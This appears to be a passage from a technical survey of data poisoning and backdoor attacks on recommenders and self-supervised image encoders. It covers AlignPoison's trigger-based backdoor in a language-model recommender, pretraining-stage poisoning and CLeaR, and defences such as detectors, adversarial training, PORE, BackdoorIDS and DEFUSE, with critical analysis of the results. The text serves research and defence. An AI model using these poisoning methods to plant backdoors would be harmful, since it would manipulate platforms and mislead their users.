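Some newer recommenders generate recommendations much as a language model generates text. Another network computes a short code with several parts for each item from its description or pictures. Similar items can have codes that start the same way. In one dataset, a digital caliper has the code 104-186-66 and a digital angle gauge has 104-196-253. The recommender takes the codes of the items in a user's history and generates the next item's code one part at a time. Such recommenders already run on major short-video platforms.

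In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a recommender that learns from the order of clicks. The trigger is a popular item, and the attacker wants the model to recommend a target item only to users who have just chosen the trigger. Each fake history consists of a few opening items, then the trigger, then the target. Ordinary shoppers activate the backdoor whenever they buy the popular item, whereas with an image backdoor the attacker has to present the trigger to the finished model.

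The attacker can query the recommender but can't see its parameters, its item codes or any real histories. AlignPoison uses the queries to choose the opening items. It looks for items that the recommender often suggests and after which the recommender already ranks the trigger highly, because real users are more likely to have such histories. It uses the best openings most often but varies them somewhat.

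Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a recommender built from a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose targets from the least popular fifth of the items. The table covers histories that end in the trigger, and shows by how many percentage points the poison raised the share of them for which the target appeared in the top ten recommendations. The poisoning rate is the share of fake histories in the training data.

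| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Random opening, no trigger | Random opening, then trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial products | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| Short videos | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

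Adding the target to the end of random histories achieved almost nothing, but putting the trigger just before it often made the attack succeed. On office products at a 1 per cent poisoning rate, choosing the opening items carefully added only 0.4 points, though it helped more at the lower rate and on short videos. The false transition from trigger to target evidently accounts for much of the attack's success, as in the counting example.

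In one test, a user had chosen cutting oil, an angle gauge and then a caliper, which was the trigger. The clean model didn't include the target, a metal hose clamp, among its top 50 recommendations. After training on data with 0.5 per cent poison, the model ranked the clamp first.

The triggers appeared hundreds or thousands of times in the clean data, while the attack added only a small number of fake histories for each. Either the real clicks that followed each trigger were spread across very many items, or the model gave the repeated false pattern more weight than simple counting would.

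The success rates apply only to people who have just chosen the trigger. If they make up 5 per cent of users and the attack adds 36.7 percentage points among them, the target reaches about 1.8 per cent of all users, which is fewer than DDSP reached in its own tests. An attacker might still find this more valuable, because a seller of hose clamps, for example, could aim them at people who are buying tools.

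Accuracy on histories that didn't end in a trigger stayed about the same on the two product datasets and fell slightly on short videos. Zhang and colleagues also tried an existing detector of fake users, set to flag 1 per cent of real users by mistake. It caught between 0 and 1.2 per cent of the fake ones, so it was no better than picking users at random.

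## Does self-supervised training make a recommender easier to poison?

Recommenders add a self-supervised task because clicks are scarce. *AsarRec* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a set of Amazon reviews of art supplies with 61,505 items, in which the average user had 8.4 interactions and the average item about ten.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed several such tasks for sequential recommenders in *S3-Rec*. One hides part of a history and trains the model to restore it. The developer pretrains the model on these tasks, then trains it to recommend items. CL4SRec, the contrastive recommender from the previous section, instead makes two altered copies of each history. If the history is tent, sleeping bag, stove, kettle, one copy might omit the stove and the other might swap the tent and the sleeping bag. An InfoNCE loss trains the model to represent the two copies similarly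 and other users' histories differently.

The gains in accuracy from self-supervised training are modest. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on video games, S3-Rec's task raised the share of users whose next choice appeared in their top ten recommendations from 4.49 to 4.75 per cent, and CL4SRec's raised it to 4.79. On news articles, S3-Rec's task lowered the share from 9.32 to 9.28 per cent, and CL4SRec's raised it to 9.39.

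Some researchers recommend the extra self-supervised task as protection against bad data, while others report that it helps attackers. They disagree partly because they measure different things. A recommender can remain accurate on average while showing an attacker's item to many more people.

### Fake histories in the pretraining data

*Poisoning Self-supervised Learning Based Sequential Recommendations* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the pretraining stage. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters and never queries it. The attacker uses a generative adversarial network to create fake histories that all include the target item. One network generates histories while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first improves until the second has trouble doing so.

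When the program hides the target during pretraining and trains the model to restore it, the model learns to treat the neighbouring items as signs that the target belongs there. The developer then starts the final training from a model that has already learned this association.

The paper reports that, with a small number of fake users, the system recommended the target item to real users thousands of times as often as before. The starting rate was probably close to zero, as with the other large multiples reported for obscure items.

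Zhao and colleagues reran the attack in the DDSP tests described in the previous section. They reported absolute figures for both CL4SRec and SASRec, which has no contrastive task, so the two can be compared. The table shows the share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target. GTA is an older attack whose fake users click on the target and on items they are predicted to like. CLeaR, described below, is an attack on contrastive recommenders.

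| Attack | Beauty, SASRec | Beauty, CL4SRec | Sports, SASRec | Sports, CL4SRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | about 0% | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| GTA | 0.47% | 0.43% | 0.87% | 0.31% |
| CLeaR | 3.51% | 0.34% | 2.98% | 1.85% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 2.45% | 2.67% | 2.87% | 3.27% |

In the pretraining attack on SASRec, about 224 fake users got the target beauty product into the top ten recommendations of roughly 550 real users. The effect is substantial, but the contrastive task doesn't seem to cause it, since the attack did nearly as well without it. When Zhao and colleagues counted the top 20 instead, the attack did slightly better against SASRec on both datasets.

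GTA, CLeaR and DDSP all did worse against CL4SRec. This doesn't show that contrastive training protects a recommender, because Zhao and colleagues used SASRec as the surrogate, and poison is often less effective against a different model. They also used only one target item per dataset.

The rerun casts some doubt on the claim that platforms would find the pretraining attack hard to detect. On beauty products, the attack cut CL4SRec's accuracy from 7.56 to 3.72 per cent, which a developer would notice at once. In the other three settings, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

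CL4SRec is trained on its two tasks together, so these results don't cover a model that one company pretrains and another finishes. *Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation* (2023) studies that case, where the attacker is the company that supplies the pretrained model. The attacker copies real users' histories and replaces an item in each with the target, so the fake histories look natural. To promote the item to a particular group, such as younger students, the attacker can copy only that group's histories. The paper reports that target items appeared hundreds of times as often after the attack. As with BadEncoder, the attacker controls the training and needs no fake accounts on the victim's platform.

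### Bringing obscure items closer to users

The best evidence that self-supervision helps attackers comes from recommenders that ignore the order of clicks. Wang, Yin and colleagues compared LightGCN with recommenders that add a contrastive loss. In one test, they used film ratings from the Chinese site DouBan and added fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones. Target items appeared in the top 50 recommendations (HR@50) for 0.23 per cent of users with LightGCN and 1.81 per cent with SSL4Rec, which contrasts altered copies of items. The rate with SSL4Rec was almost eight times as high, though still low. On MovieLens-1M, the gaps between the models were small.

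A follow-up, *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in data from DouBan, Epinions product reviews and Gowalla's records of places people visited. Even fake users who clicked on random items promoted the target more in four contrastive recommenders than in LightGCN. Overall accuracy was largely unaffected.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the follow-up, SSL4Rec's hit ratio on DouBan is at most 0.18 per cent under any of six attacks, about a tenth of the 2024 figure. With 2,831 real users, that is about five people instead of 51. The tenfold difference may come from a misplaced decimal point in one of the papers.

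Both papers attribute the vulnerability to how training arranges user and item vectors. The BPR loss pulls each user's vector towards those of the items they click on. Since many people click on the same popular items, those items and their users end up close together, with rarely clicked items at the edges. Wang, Gao and colleagues plotted 500 popular items, 500 obscure items and 500 users, and found such clusters in LightGCN on all three datasets. After they added a contrastive loss, the points were more evenly spread and the obscure items were closer to the users.

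Spreading the vectors could help an attacker. Suppose 50 popular items score at least 0.9 for nearly every user, and the attacker's target item scores 0.4. The target must gain at least 0.5 to enter those users' top 50. If spreading the vectors lowers the score of a typical user's fiftieth item to 0.5, a gain of about 0.1 is enough.

### What the mathematical argument proves

The papers support this explanation with a bound on the contrastive loss. Suppose a table Z holds one vector for each of the N users and items, and each vector has d entries. The singular values of Z, written σ₁ to σ_d, measure how far the vectors extend along d perpendicular directions. One very large value means that most vectors lie along a single line. Let $p_j$ be the j-th singular value of the first altered view multiplied by the j-th singular value of the second. With a temperature of 1, the bound is

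$$L_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}} < N\Big(\log N + \max_{j} p_j\Big) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} p_j$$

Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that minimising the loss amounts to minimising the right-hand side. That would shrink the largest product of singular values and increase the sum of them all, making the singular values more even and spreading the vectors out.

This step doesn't follow, because training can lower the loss without lowering its upper bound. The bound is also too loose to reveal much about training. InfoNCE compares vectors of length 1, so if the two views agree, the sum in the second term is fixed at N, and the largest squared singular value is at least N/d. DouBan has 39,652 users and items, and the follow-up used vectors with 128 entries. The bound is therefore always at least about 12.7 million, while the loss can't exceed about 420,000, so the inequality holds however the vectors are arranged.

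Four vectors in two dimensions are enough to show the gap between the bound and the loss. The table covers the case where the two views agree.

| Arrangement of the four vectors | Squared singular values | Loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 4 and 0 | 5.55 | 17.55 |
| Two pairs at right angles | 2 and 2 | 4.03 | 9.55 |
| Each a quarter turn from the next | 2 and 2 | 2.51 | 9.55 |

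The second and third arrangements have the same singular values and the same bound, but their losses differ. In the second, the vectors still form two tight clusters, so the singular values can be even without the items having spread out.

The conclusion is still plausible because InfoNCE pushes every vector away from its negatives, and in the table the loss falls as the vectors spread. The maps and the measured singular values are also consistent with it. But the spread has not been shown to cause the vulnerability, since adding a contrastive loss also changes other things about a recommender. A direct test would vary the spread while keeping the rest of the training fixed.

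### CLeaR

Wang, Yin and colleagues designed an attack, CLeaR, that tries to increase the spread further. The attacker knows the model and its training data, and maximises a score with two parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{attack}} = L_D + \alpha L_R$$

$$L_D = -\frac{\lVert Z v v^{\top}\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad L_R = \sum_u \sum_t g\Big(z_u\cdot z_t - \min_{i\in\Gamma_u} z_u\cdot z_i\Big)$$

The first part, L_D, rewards dispersion. Computing all the singular values at every step would be slow and numerically unstable, so the attacker multiplies a random vector by ZᵀZ to get v, which points closer to the direction along which the vectors in Z extend furthest. For example, if the squared singular values are 4 and 1, a random vector with equal components (1, 1) along the two singular directions becomes (4, 1). L_D is higher when less of Z lies along v.

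The second part, L_R, rewards a high rank for each target t. It compares the target's score for user u with the lowest score among the other items on the user's list Γ_u. The function g(x) equals x when x is positive and eˣ − 1 when it is negative. Its slope is almost 1 when the target is just below the list, but only 0.05 when the target is 3 points below. The attack therefore concentrates on users for whom the target is already close to making the list.

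The attacker can't set the victim's vectors directly, so it has to find clicks that raise this score. The program trains the model, adjusts the vectors to raise the score, and has each fake user click on the targets and on the items closest to that user's adjusted vector. It then retrains the model with those clicks and repeats the process.

In the follow-up's tests, CLeaR promoted the targets best in all 12 combinations of four contrastive recommenders and three datasets. Its advantage over the simplest attack, random fake users, ranged from 11 per cent for SSL4Rec on Gowalla to 133 per cent for SGL on Epinions. SGL makes its two views by dropping random parts of the network of clicks. In some settings, random fake users achieve much of CLeaR's effect, which fits the idea that the recommender's own training helps promote the targets.

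### The same spread helps honest new items

One reason to add a contrastive loss is to recommend less popular items more often. A new book by an unknown author starts with few clicks, like an attacker's target, and a recommender that clusters everything around bestsellers will rarely show either. Wang, Gao and colleagues call contrastive learning a "double-edged sword" because it reduces this bias towards popular items.

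A higher hit ratio for targets could therefore mean only that the recommender shows more obscure items in general. The fake clicks clearly had some effect, though, since CLeaR raised the HR@50 of targets in SGL from 0.01 to 1.01 per cent (see the first section). But an honest item might rise just as fast after the same number of real clicks. If so, the contrastive loss makes the recommender respond more strongly to a little evidence, real or fake. Comparing targets with honest items at equal numbers of clicks would show whether attackers gain more than honest sellers do, but neither paper does this.

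### Robust to noise, but perhaps not to attackers

The evidence that self-supervision protects recommenders comes mostly from experiments with random errors. Real data contains such errors because people click by accident, buy presents for others and let their children use their accounts. If training teaches a recommender to represent a user's history similarly after small changes, a few stray clicks should matter less.

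Zhang and colleagues found that this depends on the alteration. They tested five: cutting out a stretch of the history, hiding items, reordering them, inserting random items and substituting others. Inserting items helped with clean video-game data, but the benefit shrank drastically when the histories already contained many irrelevant items. AsarRec therefore trains another network to choose the alterations for each user. Training rewards pairs of altered histories that differ from each other and are hard for the recommender to match, and penalises changes that disturb the user's recent choices too much. For one user, the network mostly inserted and substituted items when the history was clean, but mostly hid and reordered them after the researchers added noise.

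The table shows the share of users whose top ten recommendations contained their next choice, with clean data and with 20 per cent noise. FMLP-Rec is a recommender with a built-in noise filter.

| Recommender | Clean data | With noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4Rec | 3.45% | 2.30% | 33% |
| GRU4Rec with S3-Rec's task | 3.39% | 2.29% | 32% |
| GRU4Rec with AsarRec | 3.75% | 2.59% | 31% |
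| FMLP-Rec | 4.64% | 2.93% | 37% |
| FMLP-Rec with S3-Rec's task | 2.41% | 1.78% | 26% |
| FMLP-Rec with AsarRec | 5.34% | 3.14% | 41% |

AsarRec gave the best accuracy in both conditions. But in the FMLP-Rec results, it lost a larger share of its accuracy to noise than the plain recommender did, and stayed ahead only because it started higher. These results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that accuracy declines more slowly with AsarRec as noise increases. The recommender trained with S3-Rec's task lost the smallest share, but that task had already halved its accuracy on clean data.

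Random noise is also a poor substitute for an attack, because it doesn't promote any particular item. The video-game data has 61,521 users, 33,243 items and about 542,000 interactions. Replacing a fifth of those interactions at random would give the average item about three false clicks. If fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones each clicked the same target once, that item would get about 615. An alteration might hide the target in one view of a fake history, but the ordinary recommendation loss still trains on the full history. AsarRec's experiments measure only overall accuracy, so they don't show whether it makes promotion attacks harder or easier.

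### A remedy and its cost to obscure items

Wang, Gao and colleagues propose a defence called SIM (spectral irregularity mitigation) that keeps the contrastive loss and looks for items whose vectors don't fit the general pattern. Fake users link a target to an unusually wide mix of people, which should give it an unusual vector. After each pass through the training data, SIM rebuilds every item's vector from only the few directions with the largest singular values. It flags item i if the error of this reconstruction, ε_i, is unusually large:

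$$\epsilon_i \ge \mu + \gamma s$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and γ sets how strict the test is. If the mean is 0.20, the standard deviation 0.05 and γ is 1, SIM flags items with an error of 0.25 or more. It doesn't delete them. During the next pass, an extra loss pushes each flagged item away from the users whose vectors are most similar to it.

The researchers say contrastive training makes this test more reliable. Without it, one direction can dominate so strongly that many honest items also fit badly.

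The table shows results for XSimGCL under attack by CLeaR. XSimGCL makes its two views by slightly altering the vectors. "Recall" is the average share of a user's held-out choices that appeared in the top 50.

| Dataset | Targets' HR@50: no defence | SIM | Flagged items deleted | Recall: no defence | SIM | Flagged items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan | 0.36% | 0% | 0% | 14.7% | 14.9% | 12.9% |
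| Epinions | 1.64% | 1.44% | 0% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| Gowalla | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 17.5% |

SIM worked well on DouBan and Gowalla but did little on Epinions, where the average user has fewer than seven interactions. Wang, Gao and colleagues write that it cut hit ratios on the first two datasets at least tenfold, but their figures include exceptions, such as SGL on Gowalla with random fake users, where the hit ratio fell only from 0.102 to 0.092 per cent.

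Deleting the flagged items removed every target on all three datasets, so SIM found the targets on Epinions too. The weakness on Epinions was in the extra loss, which should have pushed the targets away from users. The drop in recall after deletion shows that SIM also flags many items that are not targets. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a threshold of one standard deviation would flag about 16 per cent of items, or some 5,800 items on DouBan to catch ten targets.

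SIM also pushes those honest items away from their most likely buyers, and recall may not reflect the harm. In another test, the researchers skipped the detection step and applied the extra loss to 500 obscure items chosen at random, and recall rose slightly on all three datasets. Obscure items account for few of the held-out choices, so average recall can rise even when the system recommends them less. To see how much SIM harms honest sellers, a platform would have to measure separately how often it recommends new and rarely clicked items to the people who want them.

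## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A developer can try to remove poison before training, make the training less sensitive to it, repair the finished model, or check each input while the model is in use. All of these approaches have drawbacks. Some defences lower accuracy or multiply the computing time, some need clean data that the developer may not have, and most mistake some clean pictures or genuine users for poison. Tests can also make a defence look better than it is if they include only attacks whose designers knew nothing about it.

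### Looking for poison before training

The file checks proposed for web datasets detect pictures that change after a dataset's release, but they don't detect poison that was in a picture from the start. The developer has to examine the pictures themselves to find that.

Liu and colleagues tested a filter against PoisonedEncoder, an attack whose poisoned pictures all contain the same target photograph. The filter deletes exact duplicates, sorts the remaining pictures into 100 clusters by pixel values, and discards the four tightest clusters, one for each way the attack joins two pictures. It stopped the basic attack but missed nearly all of the poison after the researchers changed it slightly. Even against the basic attack, the developer must know the attack's design to choose how many clusters to discard.

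To use PatchSearch, an earlier method for finding backdoors, the developer first trains an encoder on the suspect data and groups the pictures by their features. For each picture, the program cuts out the region that most influences the features and pastes it onto other pictures. An ordinary region, such as a dog's ear, has little effect, but a trigger moves many of the other pictures into one group. The developer then removes the suspicious pictures and trains a new encoder on the rest, so the defence requires at least one extra training run.

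In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) tested PatchSearch against SSL-Backdoor. The search alone found only 23.1 per cent of the poisoned pictures. Adding a classifier that learns to recognise the poison, using 10,000 clean pictures, raised this to 98.3 per cent. PatchSearch relies on the trigger being a visible patch, so it isn't suited to triggers that cover the whole picture, like CTRL's.

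Recommender platforms can look for fake users in a similar way. A typical detector computes statistics for each account, such as how far its ratings lie from each item's average. A classifier trained on known fake accounts then uses these statistics to flag others. This works best on handmade profiles, whose random filler ratings don't reflect any recognisable taste.

A detector of this kind has little evidence to use when the fake profiles look ordinary. When Huang, Mu and colleagues tested their attack on neural recommenders, a detector missed about 30 per cent of the fake users. The detector used against AlignPoison caught almost none. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*, point out that such detectors rely on assumptions about the attack or on labelled examples of it. If a new attack doesn't match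 those assumptions or examples, the detectors may miss it and penalise real users instead.

False alarms matter because fake users are rare. Suppose a platform has 100,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. A detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of real users will flag 2,000 of them. Even if it also catches every fake user, two thirds of the accounts it flags will be genuine.

In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed STOP to detect small numbers of fake users who imitate real ones. It builds a network of users who rated the same items, discounts overlaps that could be due to chance, and sets aside users with only weak links to possible attackers. It then draws a boundary around normal behaviour among the rest. Compared with existing detectors, STOP improved the detection rate by 12.34 per cent on average and reduced false alarms by 2.75 per cent.

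The researchers also ran STOP on real data and found accounts with extreme ratings and contradictory review styles. The data has no labels, so nobody can confirm that the accounts were fake.

### Making the training less sensitive

If the poison stays in the data, the developer can still change how the model learns from it. Liu and colleagues tested three such changes against PoisonedEncoder. One was early stopping, which ends training before the encoder or the downstream classifier has fully learned the false association. This made the attack less successful but also lowered accuracy, because the model had less time to learn everything else.

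Training without random crops removes the mechanism that the attack exploits. The remaining option is to train an ensemble of many encoders, each on a small random sample of the data, and combine their downstream classifiers' predictions by vote. Liu and colleagues trained 100 encoders on 500 pictures each. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, a sample of that size contains about five poisoned pictures on average. The table shows results for STL10, a task of classifying animals and vehicles.

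| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 encoder | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 encoder | Attack success, Tiny-ImageNet encoder | Accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 71.5% | 70% | 63.7% |
| No random crops | 10% | 39.1% | 10% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble | 0% | 43.1% | 0% | 41.5% |

Both defences stopped the attack almost completely, but few developers would accept the loss of accuracy. The 10 per cent success rate without random crops comes from one success in ten trials, which may have been an ordinary misclassification. A classifier this inaccurate would assign about 7 per cent of targets to the attacker's class by chance if its errors were spread evenly across classes.

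The ensemble also comes with a proof that poisoned pictures, whatever they look like, can't change enough votes to alter the result if their number stays below a certain limit. This holds even if the attacker knows about the defence. Training each encoder on a larger sample would probably make the ensemble more accurate, but each sample would then contain more poisoned pictures, which would lower the limit.

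A recommender platform can reduce a suspicious user's influence without deleting the account. LoRec, a 2024 defence for sequential recommenders, uses a language model's general knowledge to help judge whether a click history looks like a real person's. It gives each user $u$ a weight $w_u$, and training minimises the weighted sum of the users' losses, $\sum_u w_u \ell_u$. In the earlier counting example, 100 fake users created a false transition that outranked a real one that occurred 60 times. If each fake user had a weight of 0.1 and each real user 0.9, the totals would be 10 for the false transition and 54 for the real one, so the real one would rank higher.

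A wrongly suspected person loses some influence but can still use the service, so mistakes do less harm than they would with deletion. However, attackers now use language models to write fake histories too, and a history that one model rates as plausible may get a similar rating from another.

Adversarial training doesn't try to identify anybody. It assumes that poison will shift the vectors of users and items, and trains the recommender to give good recommendations despite such shifts. Writing Θ for all the vectors, Zhang and colleagues give the usual loss as

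$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\Theta) = L(\Theta) + \lambda L(\Theta + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \arg\max_{\lVert \Delta' \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\Theta + \Delta')$$

where L is the ordinary loss, Δ is the most harmful shift of length ε or less, and λ sets how much the shifted loss counts. Sharpness-aware poisoning uses the same idea on the attacker's side.

In the earlier BPR example, the user preferred the kettle to the toaster by 2.0 points, and the loss was about 0.13. Moving the user's vector by 0.5 in the worst direction cuts that margin to 1.54 and raises the loss to about 0.19. Training on both losses encourages a larger margin, which a few fake clicks are less likely to reverse. Finding the worst shift and computing a second loss at every step roughly doubles the computation.

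Zhang and colleagues argue that the size of the shift should vary between users. Their method, PamaCF, allows larger shifts for users with longer vectors. It improved the underlying recommenders' accuracy by 13.84 per cent on average and reduced the average success of attacks by 44.92 per cent compared with the best earlier defence. These are relative changes, so a hit ratio of 1 per cent would fall to about 0.55 per cent.

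They also prove that adversarial training gives a lower error than ordinary training, with and without poison. The proof covers a simplified recommender with a single item and compares the two methods after the same number of passes through the data. In this model, the adversarial loss adds a second term to the ordinary loss, which makes the training steps larger. Part of the proven advantage may therefore come from faster learning rather than greater robustness. The experiments are better evidence, and the hardest test for such a defence is an attacker whose surrogate uses the same adversarial training.

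### A recommender with a guarantee

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, tried to end the cycle in which each new defence leads to a new attack. They applied the voting idea to recommenders and proved a guarantee that holds for any fake ratings, even if the attacker knows all the data and the whole system.

Suppose that without fake users the recommender shows user u the list $\Gamma_u$ of N items, and that after an attack it shows the list $\Gamma'_u$. The recommender is (e, r)-provably robust for that user if

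$$\min_{\text{all attacks with at most } e \text{ fake users}} \left|\Gamma_u \cap \Gamma'_u\right| \ge r$$

At least r of the original items stay on the list. If r = 3 for a list of ten items, an attacker with five fake users can replace at most seven of them.

PORE works with any recommendation method. It draws a random group of s users, trains a small recommender on that group's ratings alone, and counts the items recommended to each member as votes. After repeating this many times, PORE shows each user the N items with the most votes. If there are few fake users, many groups contain none of them, so the attack doesn't change those groups' votes.

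For a given user, what matters is the share q of possible groups containing that user that have no fake members. With n real users and e fake ones, it is

$$q = \prod_{i=0}^{e-1}\left(1 - \frac{s-1}{n+i}\right)$$

By default, each small recommender votes for one item per user and the final list has ten. To leave fewer than r of the original items on the list, the attacker has to push 11 − r other items above the weakest of the r items being protected. In the best case for the platform, the clean groups spread their votes evenly over those r items, so each gets a share q/r. The attacker controls the remaining votes and can give each of the other items (1 − q)/(11 − r). The protected items stay ahead only if

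$$\frac{q}{r} > \frac{1-q}{11-r}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad r < 11q$$

The paper's theorem leads to the same ceiling. Jia and colleagues used groups of 200 users from MovieLens-100K, which has 943. The table shows how quickly the ceiling falls.

| Fake users | Groups without fake users | Most items out of ten that PORE can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.9% | 8 |
| 2 | 62.3% | 6 |
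| 5 | 30.7% | 3 |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1 |
| 11 | 7.5% | 0 |

Most users will have a weaker guarantee than this, because their votes are more scattered. On MovieLens-1M, with 6,040 users and groups of 500, the ceiling on the guarantee reaches zero at 28 fake users. A standard attack adds 1 per cent fake users, or about 60 accounts on that dataset, so PORE's default settings guarantee nothing against it.

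Such an attack might still fail. The proof allows each fake user to rate every item in the catalogue, which a platform would easily notice. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the number of ratings per user would give a stronger guarantee. Smaller groups would also tolerate more fake users, but would reduce accuracy somewhat.

PORE's guarantee is still an improvement on earlier ones. Jia and colleagues adapted an older voting proof for classifiers to recommenders and calculated its certified precision. This is the minimum share of a user's recommendations that would be items the user wants under any attack. On the largest dataset, MovieLens-10M, a single fake user reduced the older method's certified precision to zero, while PORE still gave a guarantee.

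Voting hardly affected accuracy when there was no attack. The table shows the share of the top ten recommendations that users had rated in the data held back from training. Item-based recommendation suggests items whose ratings resemble those of items the user has already rated.

| Dataset and method | One ordinary recommender | PORE |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| MovieLens-100K, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% |
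| MovieLens-1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| MovieLens-1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These figures come from larger groups, of 300 and 1,000 users, which would make the guarantee weaker than in the calculations above. But Jia and colleagues report that group size made little difference to accuracy when there was no attack.

PORE's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. By default, it trains 100,000 recommenders. On MovieLens-100K, they process about 20 million user histories, roughly 21,000 times as many as a single recommender trained once on everybody. The recommenders can be trained in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations, but training more makes the vote estimates more precise, which allows a stronger guarantee. On MovieLens-10M, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 recommenders because each one took longer.

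To calculate r, the platform also needs ratings that it knows to be clean, which it may not have if attackers are already active. The guarantee covers damage to a user's list but not the promotion of a particular item. Even if every user keeps nine of their ten original items, the attacker's kettle could take the tenth place on every list. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to bound how many users could see a promoted item.

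### Repairing a poisoned encoder

A developer who suspects that an encoder has been poisoned can continue training it on clean pictures. Of the five defences that Liu and colleagues tested, only this fine-tuning reduced PoisonedEncoder's success without lowering accuracy. They fine-tuned for 300 passes, as many as in the original training, although each pass covered only the clean pictures.

Finding enough clean pictures is difficult. Liu and colleagues took them from the original dataset, where they knew which ones were clean, but a real developer would have to collect and check a large set by hand. A developer with enough clean pictures might prefer to train a new encoder on them and avoid the suspect data.

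CleanCLIP applies the same approach to models that learn from captions. It continues training the model to match pictures with captions on clean pairs, and also trains it to match each picture and each caption with an altered copy of itself. The added comparisons encourage each encoder to represent the content of its own input, which weakens the learned link between a trigger and the attacker's caption. But Huang and colleagues note in *BackdoorIDS* that BadCLIP, an attack that uses an optimised trigger, exposed the limits of this defence.

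### Hiding the picture piece by piece

Many developers download an encoder and never see its training data, so they can only check the pictures people submit to the finished system. Three defences from 2026 check these pictures for different signs of a trigger.

BackdoorIDS needs only the suspect encoder and the picture being checked. It divides the picture into 256 squares and hides them one at a time in random order, recording the encoder's features at each step. The features of a clean picture change gradually as more of it is hidden. In a picture with a trigger, the encoder responds almost entirely to the trigger, so the features barely change until enough of the trigger is hidden. They then change abruptly as the encoder starts responding to the rest of the picture.

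To detect the jump, the program takes the features from the first three quarters of the sequence and groups those within a set multiple of the average distance among the first five steps. If the features form more than one group, it flags the picture.

The table shows results when 5 per cent of the test pictures contained a trigger. DRUPE is an attack related to BadEncoder that makes the features of triggered pictures harder to distinguish from those of clean pictures. BadVision attacks the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures in words. Accuracy counts every flagged clean picture as an error.

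| Attack | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |
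| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0% → 3.0% | 85.3 → 68.7 (caption score) |

BackdoorIDS caught most of the triggers, but it also flagged at least a sixth of clean pictures, and in some tests a quarter or more. In the DRUPE test, it flagged 2,661 pictures, of which only 523 had a trigger. (The paper's counts for that test imply an accuracy of about 64 per cent after the defence, not 56.) That false-alarm rate might be tolerable for a door lock that can fall back on a PIN, but not for a service that has to answer every request. Stricter settings flag fewer clean pictures but miss somewhat more triggers.

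The check took about 0.2 seconds per picture for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5, which takes 9.9 seconds to answer. None of the tested attacks works by adding uncaptioned pictures to a dataset, so the results don't cover SSL-Backdoor, CTRL or BLTO. The designers of the tested attacks also didn't have BackdoorIDS in mind, so the figures may overstate its success against an attacker who plans for it.

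### Rebuilding the picture from its features

DEFUSE checks whether an encoder's features match the picture they came from. It fine-tunes an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to generate pictures from the suspect encoder's features. The generator produces something like a panda from the features of an ordinary panda photograph. If a trigger has moved those features towards "banana", the generator produces a banana or a meaningless image.

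The new picture will differ from the original in many details even when nothing is wrong, so comparing pixels doesn't work well. DEFUSE instead compares the two pictures through a trusted encoder φ, DINOv2:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \cos\Big(\phi(x),\; \phi\big(g(f(x))\big)\Big)$$

where f is the suspect encoder and g the generator. By default, it flags pictures that score below 0.1.

The defender needs ordinary pictures for fine-tuning as well as the two public models. Chen and colleagues used unpoisoned pictures from 900 ImageNet classes, but adding as many as 30,000 poisoned pictures, about 3.3 per cent, made little difference. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the other two columns if half of the test pictures had triggers, as the weakest detectors' scores suggest.

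| Attack | Triggered pictures caught | Flagged pictures that had a trigger | Implied share of clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 81.0% | 20% |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | 23% |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% | 20% |
| Patch with false captions | 98.0% | 92.3% | 8% |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | 17% |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 84.7% | 14% |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | 19% |

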